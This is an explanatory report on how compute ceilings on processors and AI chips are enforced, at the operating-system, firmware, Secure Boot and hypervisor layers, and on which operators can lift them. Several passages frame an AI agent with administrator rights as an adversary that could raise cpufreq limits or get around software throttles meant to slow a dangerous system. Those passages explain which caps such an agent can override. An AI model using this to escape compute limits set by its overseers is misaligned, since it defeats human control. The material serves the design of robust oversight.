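# Operating-System Frequency Caps and Firmware-Enforced Limits on AI Hardware

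## What is a compute ceiling, and who might want to lift it?

A compute ceiling is an upper limit on how much computation a chip can do, either per second or in total. Nearly every modern processor runs under at least one. Laptops slow down when they get hot, data-centre administrators cap graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) below their rated power, and chipmakers sell the same design at several speeds. Some of these limits are operating-system settings that anyone with administrator rights can change in seconds. Others are in firmware, the code that starts a computer or runs inside its components, and a few are built into the silicon.

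Where the limit is enforced matters mainly when someone wants to remove it. This is often a privileged operator, meaning a person or program with administrator rights over a machine and sometimes control of its firmware or physical possession of it. Examples include gamers who want a faster processor without paying more, firms that can buy only the slowed-down export version of an AI chip, and, recently, AI agents running with administrator rights.

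### Reasons to cap a chip

The ordinary reasons for a ceiling are heat and electricity. Wysocki (2017), in *CPU Performance Scaling*, part of the documentation of the Linux operating system, notes that a processor may be physically unable to hold its top speed for long because of heat or the limits of its power supply. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, call power consumption a primary bottleneck in data centres and note that administrators often respond by capping each GPU's draw. According to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), caps also let large cloud companies install less electrical capacity than the combined rated maximums of their chips, then throttle the chips during rare peaks in demand. The loss of performance can be small. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature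 review, cites an experiment in which capped GPUs running the language model LLaMA-65B used 22–24% less energy and lost 5–8% of their performance.

Product tiers are a commercial reason for a compute ceiling. According to NVIDIA (2022), the full die used in the H100, a data-centre GPU, has 144 streaming multiprocessors, the repeated blocks that do the arithmetic. The H100 for SXM5 server boards has 132 working multiprocessors, and the H100 on a standard PCIe card has 114. Buyers of the PCIe card own a chip with the same layout as the more expensive SXM5 version but cannot use all of it.

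The US government uses export controls to limit the processing performance of chips that companies may sell to certain regions. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes these controls but focuses on a newer purpose, slowing down an AI system that has become dangerous. Ma and colleagues argue that risk grows with both how intelligent a system is and how fast it acts. If its hardware slows, the system must either take longer to produce work of the same quality, which gives people time to investigate, or switch to a weaker model to keep up its pace. They want the limit in hardware because an agent needs broad access to its machine to be useful, and that access extends to the software safeguards running there.

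The argument is good for harms that depend on speed or volume. It is weaker for a single harmful act that takes few computations, since a slow system can still carry it out. It also assumes that the system has no other machines to move to.

An important difference among these purposes is whether anyone has a reason to evade the cap. A company that caps its own GPUs to save electricity has no such reason, but the buyer of a cheaper tier does, and so does a company restricted by an export rule. A misbehaving AI agent may have one too.

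### Frequency, voltage and power

A processor works in steps timed by a clock signal. The clock frequency is the number of steps, or cycles, per second. One megahertz (MHz) is a million cycles per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion. Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives the transistors, and a faster clock generally needs a higher voltage. Power, measured in watts, is the energy the chip uses per second. Most processors can switch between several combinations of frequency and voltage, which engineers call P-states.

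The power that a chip spends on switching its transistors follows an approximate rule, which Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, state as

dynamic power ∝ voltage² × frequency

Halving the frequency at a constant voltage therefore halves the dynamic power. If the slower clock also allows the voltage to drop by a fifth, dynamic power falls to 0.8² × 0.5, or 32% of its original level. The chip then does half the work per second for about a third of the dynamic power, which is why slowing down often saves energy. It does not always, because memory and waiting chips keep drawing power during the longer run. Sharma and colleagues found that running at the lowest available frequency could cancel much of the saving.

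An operator can cap the chip's clock speed directly or set a power limit in watts, which makes the chip lower its clocks when it would otherwise draw more. A power limit restrains computation less tightly because, as *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* explains, it has no effect while the workload's power draw stays below it.

### The arithmetic of peak throughput

A chip's peak throughput is the number of operations it would complete each second if all its arithmetic units worked on every cycle. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, give it as a product of three numbers:

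peak rate = units × operations per unit per cycle × cycles per second

For the SXM version of the H100, the units are the 132 multiprocessors. Each completes 4,096 dense 16-bit operations per cycle on its Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, and for this kind of arithmetic those circuits run at up to 1,830 MHz:

132 × 4,096 × 1,830,000,000 ≈ 989,400,000,000,000

That is about 989 trillion operations per second, or 989 teraFLOPS. At first sight NVIDIA's product page disagrees, because it lists 1,979 teraFLOPS for 16-bit Tensor Core work. The larger figure assumes sparsity, a feature that exploits regular patterns of zeros in a neural network and doubles the standard rate. Half of 1,979 is 989.5, so the two agree. (The word "dense" in the worked example means that no such doubling applies.)

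The formula also requires the correct clock speed. Parts of an H100 multiprocessor other than the Tensor Cores can run at 1,980 MHz, but using that speed in the formula would give about 1,070 teraFLOPS, more than the chip can reach in 16-bit matrix work. For the newer GB200, Pedersen and colleagues found no published Tensor Core clock, so they used the general clock of 2,062 MHz. With 148 multiprocessors each performing 8,192 operations per cycle, the result is about 2,500 teraFLOPS, which matches NVIDIA's specification.

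A chipmaker that wants a slower product can cut one or more of the three factors. The PCIe version of the H100 has 14% fewer multiprocessors than the SXM5 version, but NVIDIA's preliminary figures at launch put its peak about 20% lower, at 800 teraFLOPS compared with 1,000. Both versions use the same multiprocessor design, so most of the remaining gap must come from a slower clock. A slower clock is consistent with the PCIe version's power rating, which NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 lists as 350 watts, compared with 700 for the SXM5 version.

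### A cap on the rate is not a cap on the total

A chip's peak computing rate is proportional to its clock frequency. An H100 held to 915 MHz, half its maximum Tensor Core clock, can do at most 495 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. But the cap doesn't change the number of operations a job requires, so an operator can still complete the job by using more chips or running it for more days.

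| H100s | Clock | Days | Peak rate per chip | Most operations possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,830 MHz | 1 | 989 trillion/s | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1 | 915 MHz | 1 | 495 trillion/s | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2 | 915 MHz | 1 | 495 trillion/s | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1 | 915 MHz | 2 | 495 trillion/s | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ |

The second chip is not a perfect substitute, since chips that share a job lose time exchanging data. Still, a rate cap alone delays a large training run or makes it more expensive but cannot prevent it. It is more effective against harms that must happen quickly, such as an attack that has to finish before anyone notices. Capping the total instead requires a meter that counts operations and keeps its count through a restart, and a way to add up the counts of many chips.

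Real workloads also seldom approach the peak that the formula gives. Pedersen and colleagues ran a large matrix multiplication continuously on an H100 and found that heat and power management held the clock to an average of 1,352 MHz, which would put the peak at about 731 teraFLOPS. Across 608 production training jobs, useful arithmetic averaged about 25% of the theoretical peak. Much of the lost time is spent moving data and waiting for other chips, which a faster clock does little to reduce.

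So a clock cap can slow work much less than the formula suggests. Sharma and colleagues tested reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a language model writes answers and then learns from their scores. In one configuration, they held the H100s that generated text to 1,500 MHz and the H100s that trained the model to 1,200 MHz, well below the 1,980 MHz the chips otherwise reached. Energy per unit of training fell by 28.2% and throughput by only 0.36%, because each group of chips was idle for long stretches while the other worked.

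Power limits can have even less uniform effects. In tests on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that a model answering a single request produced about 48 tokens (word fragments) per second under every cap from 600 to 400 watts. At 300 watts, its speed fell by a factor of 3.1. Ujeniya and colleagues also found that H200 GPUs with a 200-watt limit drew about 250 watts on average during memory-heavy work. Anyone who sets a ceiling in megahertz or watts therefore has to measure its effect on the specific workload.

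### Where a limit can sit

Computers have layers, and code at a lower layer can generally override a limit set above it.

The application is the top layer. A program that serves an AI model might restrict how many requests it handles each minute, and that limit lasts until someone edits the program or runs a different one. The operating system's settings are the next layer down. Linux keeps a maximum frequency for each group of processor cores, known as the policy limit, in a file. Wysocki's documentation describes this file as read-write, so writing a new number to it changes the limit. The kernel, the central part of the operating system, reads that number and requests a suitable P-state from the hardware. Anyone who can replace or modify the kernel can make it ignore the file.

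Platform firmware (BIOS or UEFI) sets up the computer before the operating system starts. It can pass Linux an upper limit on frequency, which Linux displays in a separate file. Wysocki remarks that such limits often result from unintentional BIOS settings. The operating system applies this limit, so the limit is only as secure as the operating system. Firmware can set a stronger limit in the hardware and lock it until the next restart.

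Device firmware runs on small controllers inside a component such as a GPU, apart from the main operating system. According to NVIDIA's white paper, the H100 starts only firmware that the company has authenticated, and a mechanism on the die checks that the device's owner, such as a cloud provider, has not tampered with it. These checks protect the firmware's code but do not by themselves protect a clock or power setting, because genuine firmware may be designed to accept new settings from an administrator.

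Fuses and circuits set the lowest-level limits. A fuse is a one-time setting that the manufacturer makes in the silicon, for example to disable part of a chip. Software cannot re-enable multiprocessors that the factory has permanently disabled on an H100.

### Who can reach which layer

Five kinds of operator differ in how far down they can go. The table gives the usual case, and particular machines depart from it.

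| Operator | Can usually change | Usually cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Their own programs | System-wide settings |
| Root, the Linux administrator account | Almost any operating-system setting, and often the kernel | Locked firmware settings, signed firmware, fuses |
| Someone who controls the firmware | Start-up settings, and firmware code where no signature check prevents it | Firmware that needs another party's signature, fuses |
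| Someone who possesses the hardware | Parts and connections on the board | Circuits inside the chip, short of specialist laboratory work |
| Manufacturer holding the signing keys | Any firmware the chip will accept as genuine | Fuses already set in chips it has sold |

In the table, "signed firmware" means firmware that the hardware will run only if it carries a valid cryptographic signature, usually the manufacturer's. Holding the signing keys gives the manufacturer a power that others lack, and anyone who steals the keys gains the same power.

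One person can hold several of these roles. A hobbyist with a desktop computer is user, root, firmware controller and possessor at once. A cloud customer may be root inside a rented virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on hardware shared with other customers) but have no more control over the physical processor than an ordinary user.

A compute ceiling can hold against an operator only if that operator cannot change it, either directly or by indirect means such as replacing the code that enforces it. The Linux policy limit holds against an ordinary user but not against root. No one who handles an H100 after it leaves the factory can restore its missing multiprocessors. A ceiling that the operator can lift does no harm when the operator wants the cap, as with the company saving electricity, but it defeats the purpose of an export rule or a limit on a dangerous AI system.

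Ma and colleagues design their throttle to withstand a strong adversary, which may be an AI model with broad software access to its machine, a person who has the chip in hand, or both together. They assume only that neither can alter the circuits on the chip, so they build the throttle into those circuits and give it no interface that software can see. The throttle still needs a signal for when to slow down and when to stop. If that signal comes from outside, they require the chip to check it cryptographically, which means whoever holds the key can set the limit.

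## How do SpeedStep and cpufreq set a processor's speed, and who can change it?

SpeedStep is Intel's technology for changing a processor's clock frequency and voltage while it runs. Cpufreq is the part of the Linux kernel that decides which speed to request, often many times a second. Both exist mainly to save energy, but cpufreq's policy limits also give an administrator a simple way to slow a processor.

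### From request to clock

Intel introduced the current version, Enhanced Intel SpeedStep, in the Pentium M, a laptop processor. According to Intel's *Power and Thermal Management*, a chapter of its manual for system programmers, earlier versions had to put the processor into a deep sleep and hold back traffic on the system bus during every speed change. The enhanced version moved the controls into registers inside the processor and reduced this overhead, so software could change the speed much more often.

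System software changes the processor's speed by writing a 16-bit code for the target P-state into a control register. The processor selects a voltage to suit the new frequency and the number of active cores, then moves to it at a controlled rate. According to Intel, the phase-locked loop (the circuit that generates the clock signal) locks on to the new frequency once the voltage is ready. If software sends another request in the meantime, the processor finishes the first change before starting the second. A separate status register shows the P-state in effect, which may differ from the last one software requested.

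Processors of this type accept writes to the control register only from code with kernel privileges. An ordinary program therefore cannot set the speed directly, and Intel advises applications and performance tools to leave both registers alone.

In the design that Intel describes, all active cores share one frequency and voltage. If they request different P-states, the processor uses the highest.

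### The three layers of cpufreq

Cpufreq has three layers, which Wysocki calls the core, governors and drivers. The core contains the common code and the files that people and programs use to adjust the system. Governors are algorithms that estimate how much speed the current work needs. Drivers turn a governor's request into the register writes that a particular family of processors requires. Linux can use different governors for different processor cores at the same time, but only one driver.

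Linux schedules work on logical CPUs, each of which is either a whole core or one of the hardware threads that share a core. Cpufreq groups the logical CPUs that share a speed control and gives each group a policy, which includes a governor and the policy limits, a minimum and a maximum frequency.

| Governor | Speed it requests |
|---|---|
| performance | The policy maximum |
| powersave | The policy minimum |
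| userspace | A number that a program outside the kernel supplies |
| ondemand | A speed proportional to recent load, or the policy maximum once load passes a threshold |
| conservative | A slightly higher or lower speed each time, by default in steps of 5% of the policy maximum |
| schedutil | A speed calculated from the scheduler's own estimate of how busy the CPU is |

Every governor's requests stay within the policy limits. According to *CPUFreq Governors*, an older guide for kernel developers by Brodowski, Golde and colleagues, the core keeps the target frequency between the minimum and maximum, and the driver then sets the closest frequency that the hardware offers.

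With schedutil, a speed change begins in the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which task runs where. The scheduler calls the governor when a task joins the queue and at regular intervals. The governor calculates a frequency, cpufreq raises or lowers it if it falls outside the policy limits, and the driver writes the corresponding code to the control register. The processor then adjusts its voltage and clock.

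### A worked example

According to Wysocki, developers generally regard schedutil as the replacement for the older ondemand and conservative governors. For ordinary tasks it uses this formula:

f = 1.25 × f₀ × util / max

Here, util is a running estimate of how busy recent tasks have kept the CPU, and max is the highest value it can reach, so util/max is utilisation as a fraction. If the estimate already allows for changes in clock speed, f₀ is the highest frequency the CPU supports. Otherwise it is the current frequency.

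Suppose f₀ is 3.5 GHz and utilisation is 60%:

1.25 × 3.5 GHz × 0.60 = 2.625 GHz

A policy maximum of 2.0 GHz reduces this request to 2.0 GHz, while a maximum of 3.0 GHz leaves it unchanged. The next table repeats the calculation at other levels of utilisation.

| Utilisation | Result of the formula | Request under a 3.0 GHz limit | Request under a 2.0 GHz limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.31 GHz | 1.31 GHz | 1.31 GHz |
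| 60% | 2.625 GHz | 2.625 GHz | 2.0 GHz |
| 80% | 3.5 GHz | 3.0 GHz | 2.0 GHz |
| 100% | 4.375 GHz, above the hardware maximum | 3.0 GHz | 2.0 GHz |

The 2.0 GHz limit has no effect until utilisation reaches about 46%, and the 3.0 GHz limit has no effect until it reaches about 69%.

The factor of 1.25 provides some spare capacity, so a cap can reduce the work done by a smaller percentage than it reduces the frequency. At 60% utilisation, the tasks need roughly 60% of 3.5 billion cycles per second, or 2.1 billion. A core capped at 2.0 GHz supplies 2.0 billion, only about 5% less than the tasks need, although the cap has lowered the clock by 24%.

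Tasks that spend most of their time waiting for memory lose even less. Some AMD processors directly measure how sensitive each workload is to frequency, on a scale from 0 to 100%, where 0 means a faster clock is not expected to help at all. An optional driver uses this measurement to choose lower frequencies for work that would gain little from higher ones.

Schedutil does not apply the formula to real-time tasks, which have strict deadlines or high priority, but immediately requests the policy maximum for them. It also requests the policy maximum for a short time after a task has been waiting for a disk or other device.

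### User-space settings that need root

Changing a policy limit normally requires root, although people often describe these limits as user-space settings. User space is everything that runs outside the kernel, including programs that run as root.

The restriction comes from ordinary file permissions. The Linux kernel's source code gives cpufreq's writable files the permission code 0644, which lets their owner, root, read and write them and lets everyone else only read them. An ordinary user can therefore see the current maximum speed but not change it.

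Brodowski and colleagues write that the userspace governor lets "the user", or any program running as root, choose a specific frequency, but the user also needs permission to write to the file that sets it. Brodowski's *CPUFreq User Guide* adds that the chosen speed takes effect only within the policy limits.

An administrator can share this right with others. The ArchWiki, a reference site for Arch Linux users, describes a graphical tool that lets any logged-in member of the "wheel" group change the governor and both frequency limits. By convention, "wheel" contains the people who may act as administrator. The tool gets the privileges it needs through a system service, so they can change a limit without logging in as root.

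File permissions apply equally to people and programs, so an AI agent running as root can also change the limits. The kernel checks that the new maximum is not below the minimum, but not who set the previous maximum or why.

The limits are also lost when the machine restarts. When Linux starts, the driver sets up each policy from the frequencies that the hardware supports. An administrator who wants a permanent cap needs a service that reapplies it each time.

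### Turbo speeds

Many processors can briefly run faster than they can sustain. Intel calls this Turbo Boost. It uses spare power and cooling capacity to speed up one or more cores, for example when the others are idle. In sample server output from Lenovo Press (2024), the top speed is 2.7 GHz with one active core, 2.6 GHz with two, and 2.5 GHz with three or four.

Linux controls the speed of most recent Intel processors through a driver called intel_pstate. Wysocki (2017), in *intel_pstate CPU Performance Scaling Driver*, divides a processor's P-states at a turbo threshold, the highest speed outside the turbo range. The processor can generally sustain speeds up to the threshold, but above it the processor can take over from the driver and choose its own turbo speeds.

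Some processors can exceed a limit set inside the turbo range. Suppose a processor has a turbo threshold of 3.0 GHz and a top turbo speed of 4.5 GHz, and software sets a core to 3.6 GHz. Intel's Sandy Bridge generation would not take that core above 3.6 GHz. On later generations, any request in the turbo range allows the core to use the whole range, so it might run at 4.5 GHz. A request for 3.0 GHz or less does not allow turbo speeds.

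An administrator can also forbid turbo speeds with an intel_pstate setting. If the policy maximum was above the threshold, it falls to the threshold. When an administrator allows turbo again, the driver restores the old maximum, unless someone has written a new one in the meantime.

A second driver, acpi-cpufreq, represents turbo less clearly. It uses a list of P-states that firmware supplies through ACPI, the standard for describing a machine's hardware and power controls to the operating system. By convention, the list shows the whole turbo range as one entry, 1 MHz above the highest ordinary speed. On the imaginary processor, the list would show 3,001 MHz for a state that can reach 4.5 GHz. The driver normally disables turbo by avoiding this top entry. But firmware can move the turbo threshold on some processors. If the list does not match the new threshold, several entries may lie in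 the turbo range, and avoiding only the top one leaves turbo speeds available.

### When the processor chooses its own speed

With SpeedStep, the operating system chooses a P-state and the processor carries out the change. Newer Intel processors can choose P-states themselves, which Linux documentation calls hardware-managed P-states (HWP). Intel describes HWP's performance levels as an abstract scale that does not correspond to fixed frequencies.

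Software still guides the choice by setting a minimum and a maximum level, and it can add a preference between speed and energy saving on a scale from 0 to 255. It can also set a desired level, but it usually leaves that field at zero so that the processor selects the level. Once software has switched the feature on, SpeedStep's older control register has no effect, and Intel notes that only a reset switches the feature off.

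Intel describes the maximum as a hint and adds that "excursions above the limit requested by OS are possible" because the cores have to coordinate with one another and with other parts of the chip. The processor also reports its most efficient performance level and may not stay within a maximum set below that, so it might exceed a very low cap set by an administrator.

On processors with hardware-managed P-states, intel_pstate normally runs in what Wysocki calls active mode. In that mode, the driver bypasses cpufreq's governors, writes the speed limits into hardware registers and lets the processor choose a speed between them. In passive mode, the driver accepts requests from a cpufreq governor such as schedutil. If hardware-managed P-states are on, it passes those requests to the processor as hints.

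Active mode reuses two governor names for different behaviour. The ordinary powersave governor requests the lowest speed that the policy allows. In active mode, "powersave" usually makes the processor place more weight on saving energy, but the processor can still run fast when there is work to do, so this setting does not hold the clock at its minimum.

The driver also has a global maximum, expressed as a percentage of the highest turbo performance level. It cannot request more than the lower of this maximum and the logical CPU's policy maximum, both of which root can change. For example, if the highest turbo speed is 4.0 GHz, a global maximum of 70% corresponds to about 2.8 GHz, so a policy maximum of 3.0 GHz has no further effect.

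Shashank Balaji, an engineer at Sony, found another case in which a processor may not run at the requested speed. In May 2025, Balaji proposed a change to the kernel's documentation of the userspace governor (mailing-list archive Patchew, 2025). On a processor with hardware-managed P-states, the driver passes the requested frequency to the processor as a minimum and keeps the policy limit as the maximum. Someone who requests 1.5 GHz under a 3.0 GHz policy limit may get any speed between the two. Balaji called this behaviour "slightly surprising" because the existing documentation described the governor as a way to set the frequency.

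AMD's current approach is similar. *amd-pstate CPU Performance Scaling Driver* (Huang, 2021) explains that AMD's Linux driver relies on Collaborative Processor Performance Control (CPPC), a part of the ACPI standard. Intel's hardware-managed P-states implement the same standard. The Linux kernel documentation's *Collaborative Processor Performance Control (CPPC)* describes registers for requesting a performance level and for measuring the performance each CPU delivers, so software can compare the two.

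### Cores that run faster than their own limit

A policy maximum limits the speed Linux requests for a logical CPU. The CPU can run faster than that if it shares hardware with another logical CPU that has a higher limit, and Wysocki documents two cases of this.

The first occurs on processors that cannot set a different P-state for each core. Suppose an administrator limits core A to 2.0 GHz but allows core B to run at 3.5 GHz. When core B requests 3.5 GHz, the shared clock rises and core A also runs at 3.5 GHz, even though its policy maximum is still set to 2.0 GHz.

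Hyper-threading, Intel's name for running two hardware threads on one core, can have the same effect even when every core has its own P-state. Both threads on a core must run at the same clock speed, so if one requests more speed, the other also exceeds its policy limit.

These cases are easy to miss because intel_pstate creates a separate policy for every logical CPU, so Linux displays a separate maximum for each thread even when the threads share a clock. To slow one thread reliably, an administrator has to apply the cap to every logical CPU that can raise that thread's speed.

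On a shared server, an ordinary user might speed up a capped core by running a demanding program on an uncapped one, even if nobody is trying to defeat the cap. This is harmless if the administrator only wanted to save some electricity, but it means the cap can't guarantee that a program never runs above a certain speed.

The speed that Linux displays may not reveal the problem either. According to Wysocki, one of cpufreq's files usually contains the last frequency that the driver requested, which may differ from the real one. A better check uses two counters in the processor. One counts at a fixed reference rate while the core is active, and the other counts at the actual clock speed. In a sample record from Wysocki's documentation, the reference counter advanced by 1,143,818 and the actual counter by 1,230,607:

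1,230,607 ÷ 1,143,818 ≈ 1.076

The core had therefore averaged about 7.6% more than its reference speed while it was working. The record lists the result as 2.47 GHz.

Actual speed can also fall below what software requested. A datasheet from Intel (2026) describes a thermal monitor that starts when any part of the processor package reaches its maximum operating temperature. The monitor lowers the frequency and voltage of the cores and can repeatedly stop and start their clocks until the chip cools. Power limits, including those that firmware locks at start-up, can also reduce the speed.

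### Limits that firmware passes to the operating system

Platform firmware passes its frequency limit to Linux through two ACPI objects. The first, _PSS, is a list of P-states that starts with the fastest. The second, _PPC, is the position in that list where the currently permitted states begin.

Suppose _PSS lists 3.5, 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 GHz. The states are numbered from zero, so a _PPC value of 0 permits all of them. A value of 2 makes 2.5 GHz the highest permitted speed. Firmware can change the _PPC value while the machine is running, for instance to reduce power use, and then notify Linux.

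Grover, Diefenbaugh and colleagues' *ACPI Processor P-States Library* is the kernel code that handles this exchange. It reads the _PPC number, finds the corresponding frequency in the list and adds that frequency to cpufreq as another upper limit. If an administrator sets a higher policy maximum, the kernel reduces it to the firmware's value. The kernel also reports to the firmware whether it has applied a change.

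Cpufreq shows the resulting limit in a file called bios_limit. According to Brodowski, the limit's causes include mistaken BIOS settings and restrictions from a service processor, a small controller that manages a server independently of its main operating system. The kernel has a setting to ignore _PPC, intended for machines that the BIOS limits by mistake.

The effect of a firmware limit also depends on the driver, and the same number may cap the processor under acpi-cpufreq but have no effect under intel_pstate. The acpi-cpufreq driver can use only the P-states in the _PSS list. The intel_pstate driver gets its information from the processor and makes the entire range available, including speeds that the list omits. Wysocki adds that intel_pstate takes _PPC limits into account by default only if the firmware identifies the machine as an enterprise or performance server. On other machines,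 an administrator has to turn this on.

Linux uses acpi-cpufreq by default on platforms that work better with it, but a start-up option can make it use intel_pstate instead. Wysocki warns that this may prevent thermal controls and power capping from working as expected if they rely on ACPI's information about P-states. A power cap that appears to belong to the platform can therefore depend on the operating system's choice of driver. The warning covers only features that rely on this information, not every power limit in the processor.

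Firmware can also manage performance in place of Linux. Lenovo Press describes several modes for Lenovo's Intel servers, which an administrator selects in the firmware's set-up menu. In the cooperative modes, Linux provides hints and the processor sets its own speed. In the autonomous mode, the firmware takes over performance management. Neither intel_pstate nor acpi-cpufreq then loads on Linux 5.1 and later, so Linux has no cpufreq driver through which to apply a policy limit. Control passes to whoever can change the firmware's settings, who is often the same administrator.

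### What the limits were designed for

The developers of these tools were concerned with battery life, heat and performance. Brodowski and colleagues describe clock scaling as "a nice method to save battery power". Intel recommends lowering the maximum performance level for low-priority work that would otherwise make the processor run fast and waste energy.

The speed controls were designed to be easy to change. Wysocki explains that Linux includes a switch for turbo speeds, even though many computers already have one in their firmware, because changing the firmware setting requires a restart, which may be impractical. A laptop user may want to turn turbo off when the machine switches to battery power, and an engineer comparing two programs may want it off to get repeatable results. Both will probably want it back on soon afterwards. A limit that was hard for the administrator to change would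 be worse for these purposes.

For the same reason, a low policy maximum in cpufreq does not bind root. The file contains one number, which the kernel applies until root writes another. An employer, a regulator or an AI developer might choose that number for a serious reason, but cpufreq handles it exactly as it handles a number that a laptop owner chose to extend battery life.

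## Can an operating system hold a limit against its own administrator?

Root can normally change the kernel's code as well as its settings, so a rule written into the kernel is not automatically safe from root. Linux can take away some of that power with kernel lockdown, which stops root from tampering with the running kernel. It can also rely on Secure Boot, a firmware feature that blocks software from starting without an approved signature. Virtual machines further separate root from the physical processor.

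### What lockdown stops root from doing

Linux has included a feature called lockdown since version 5.4. According to its manual page, *kernel_lockdown(7)*, it is meant to prevent "both direct and indirect access to a running kernel image". Direct access means reading or writing the kernel's memory. Indirect access includes loading a module, which is code, such as a driver, added to the kernel while it runs. With lockdown on, the kernel accepts a module only if it has a valid signature or passes a separate integrity check. The same rule applies when root tries to replace the running kernel without a full restart.

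Lockdown also stops root from writing to model-specific registers, the processor registers that hold P-state requests and power limits. It blocks changes to the firmware's ACPI tables too, so root cannot replace the firmware's list of permitted speeds.

| Action by root | With lockdown on |
|---|---|
| Writing directly to a processor's model-specific registers | Blocked |
| Loading an unsigned kernel module | Blocked, unless the integrity check approves it |
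| Overriding the firmware's ACPI tables | Blocked |
| Changing a cpufreq policy limit | Not among the restrictions |
| Changing a power limit through the kernel's own driver | Not among the restrictions |

The last two rows matter most for a compute ceiling. In March 2026, a Linux user complained to the kernel's security mailing list that the block on register access prevented people from adjusting standard settings such as RAPL, Intel's system for limiting a processor's average power (Tashkinov, 2026, *x86/msr + lockdown*). Wysocki (2026) replied in the same thread that the kernel already has a documented driver for those limits, and another for the temperature at which an Intel processor starts to slow itself down.

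Lockdown stops root from writing arbitrary values to the registers, but root can still ask the kernel to write ordinary ones. This fits lockdown's purpose, because a driver that changes a power limit at root's request leaves the kernel's code intact. Unless firmware has locked a power limit, an administrator can therefore raise it on a locked-down machine in the same documented way as on any other.

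A company could build a stricter limit from the same parts. It could write a kernel with a fixed maximum frequency and no file for changing it, sign that kernel, and use lockdown to stop root from modifying it. It would also have to check that no start-up option or alternative driver could undo the cap. Root would then need to find a flaw in the kernel or boot a different kernel. This hypothetical design is the best case for a software limit, and cpufreq's ordinary policy limit has none of these protections.

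### Secure Boot and its keys

The company would need Secure Boot to stop root from starting a different kernel. According to the US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), platform firmware holds an allow list and a deny list of certificates and file fingerprints. It runs a start-up program only if the program matches the allow list and does not match the deny list. The firmware checks the bootloader, which loads the operating system, and the bootloader usually then checks the kernel.

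Two further levels of keys protect these lists. A change to either list needs a signature from a Key Exchange Key or the Platform Key, and only the Platform Key can approve a change to the Key Exchange Keys. Each machine has one Platform Key. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* states that this key typically belongs to the hardware manufacturer, and that Microsoft and the manufacturer may both hold Key Exchange Keys. Most Linux systems add a list of Machine Owner Keys, which lets Linux distributors (the organisations that package Linux for users) sign kernels and modules with their own certificates.

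Like the H100's firmware checks, Secure Boot protects code, not settings, so a correctly signed Linux kernel still accepts whatever policy limit root writes.

Secure Boot doesn't necessarily turn on lockdown either. Ross (2026), in *[PATCH] man/man7/kernel_lockdown.7* proposed deleting the manual page's statement that it does so automatically on most modern machines. Ross wrote that this was true of Fedora, a popular Linux distribution, but probably never of the standard kernel, because Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, had rejected the idea. Nicolas Bouchinet (2026), another kernel developer, confirmed in the same discussion that the standard kernel had never included this behavior. The kernel's build settings, in */linux/security/lockdown/Kconfig*, leave lockdown off by default. Administrators therefore have to check lockdown separately, even if they have confirmed that Secure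 Boot is on.

Developers also disagree about how easy lockdown should be to turn off. In a July 2025 discussion of a patch that would have tied it to Secure Boot, Bouchinet objected that users would have to disable a firmware security feature just to escape a kernel feature, and suggested a start-up option instead. Moore (2025), in *[PATCH 0/2] Secure Boot lock down* replied that this would be awkward because lockdown takes effect before the kernel reads those options. Such an option would be convenient for a laptop's owner but a weakness for a company trying to restrict its own administrators, since root can often edit the start-up options.

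Secure Boot has had serious failures. According to the NSA, some manufacturers shipped machines with unsafe test keys, and the BlackLotus malware could leave a machine reporting that Secure Boot was fully enforced when part of it no longer was.

### Owners and hired administrators

A machine's owner can usually turn off Secure Boot or install different keys from the firmware's set-up menu. The NSA treats this control as legitimate and publishes guidance on how organisations can customise their keys. An owner who wants to remove a software cap can therefore approve a kernel without it. Lockdown and Secure Boot protect the owner's choices from other people, including malware authors, but they do not normally stop the owner from overriding a limit that someone else has set.

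A hired administrator may have root without any of these firmware powers. *Lockdown*, a support page from Red Hat, whose Linux system is widely used on servers, says customers can disable lockdown by turning off Secure Boot in the server's BIOS, and that "there is no other way". An administrator with root cannot do this if the owner keeps the firmware password and limits physical access to the server.

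This separation depends on who holds which password, and many organisations give the same person both root and firmware access. Locking the server room is not enough, because a server may also have a service processor that lets an administrator open the firmware menu remotely. An owner who wants strict separation can install a unique Platform Key on each machine. The NSA warns that this makes later changes slower and more complicated, because each machine then needs its own signed update.

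Secure Boot has no built-in way to prove its state to an outsider, such as a regulator or distant business partner. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in many computers, can record the machine's Secure Boot keys and lists and include that record in an attestation. But the record does not contain the current frequency limit, so it is the same whether cpufreq holds a core to 2 GHz or lets it run at 4 GHz.

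### Root in a virtual machine

Cloud companies commonly divide one physical computer, the host, into several virtual machines, or guests. Software called a hypervisor controls how much memory and processor time each guest gets and which hardware it can use. A customer with root in a guest can replace the guest's kernel and still have no control over the host's clock. This works without locking down the guest, because the power controls are outside it.

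Guest virtual machines often have no frequency controls. *VM-CPUFreq for x86*, a 2023 Linux Plumbers Conference talk, described this as a problem because it could waste energy and reduce performance. A newer Linux driver lets a guest request a speed, but Dai and Kannan's *Virtual CPUFreq* describes the request as "a hint to the host". According to the Linux kernel's *cpufreq* entry that introduced the driver, the host uses this hint when it schedules the guest's work and chooses the physical frequency. If a guest's root user requests 3.5 GHz, the host can still choose 2 GHz.

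Cloud companies have reasons to want such a cap. In 2022, Jack Allister proposed a change to Linux that would run a guest at a lower frequency, so that a customer on a new, fast host could get the same performance as on an older one. Another developer, Peter Zijlstra, objected that the host, not the guest, should enforce such a limit. Paolo Bonzini (2022) answered that Allister's version did enforce it in the host, but thought its method would not be acceptable outside Amazon's data centres.

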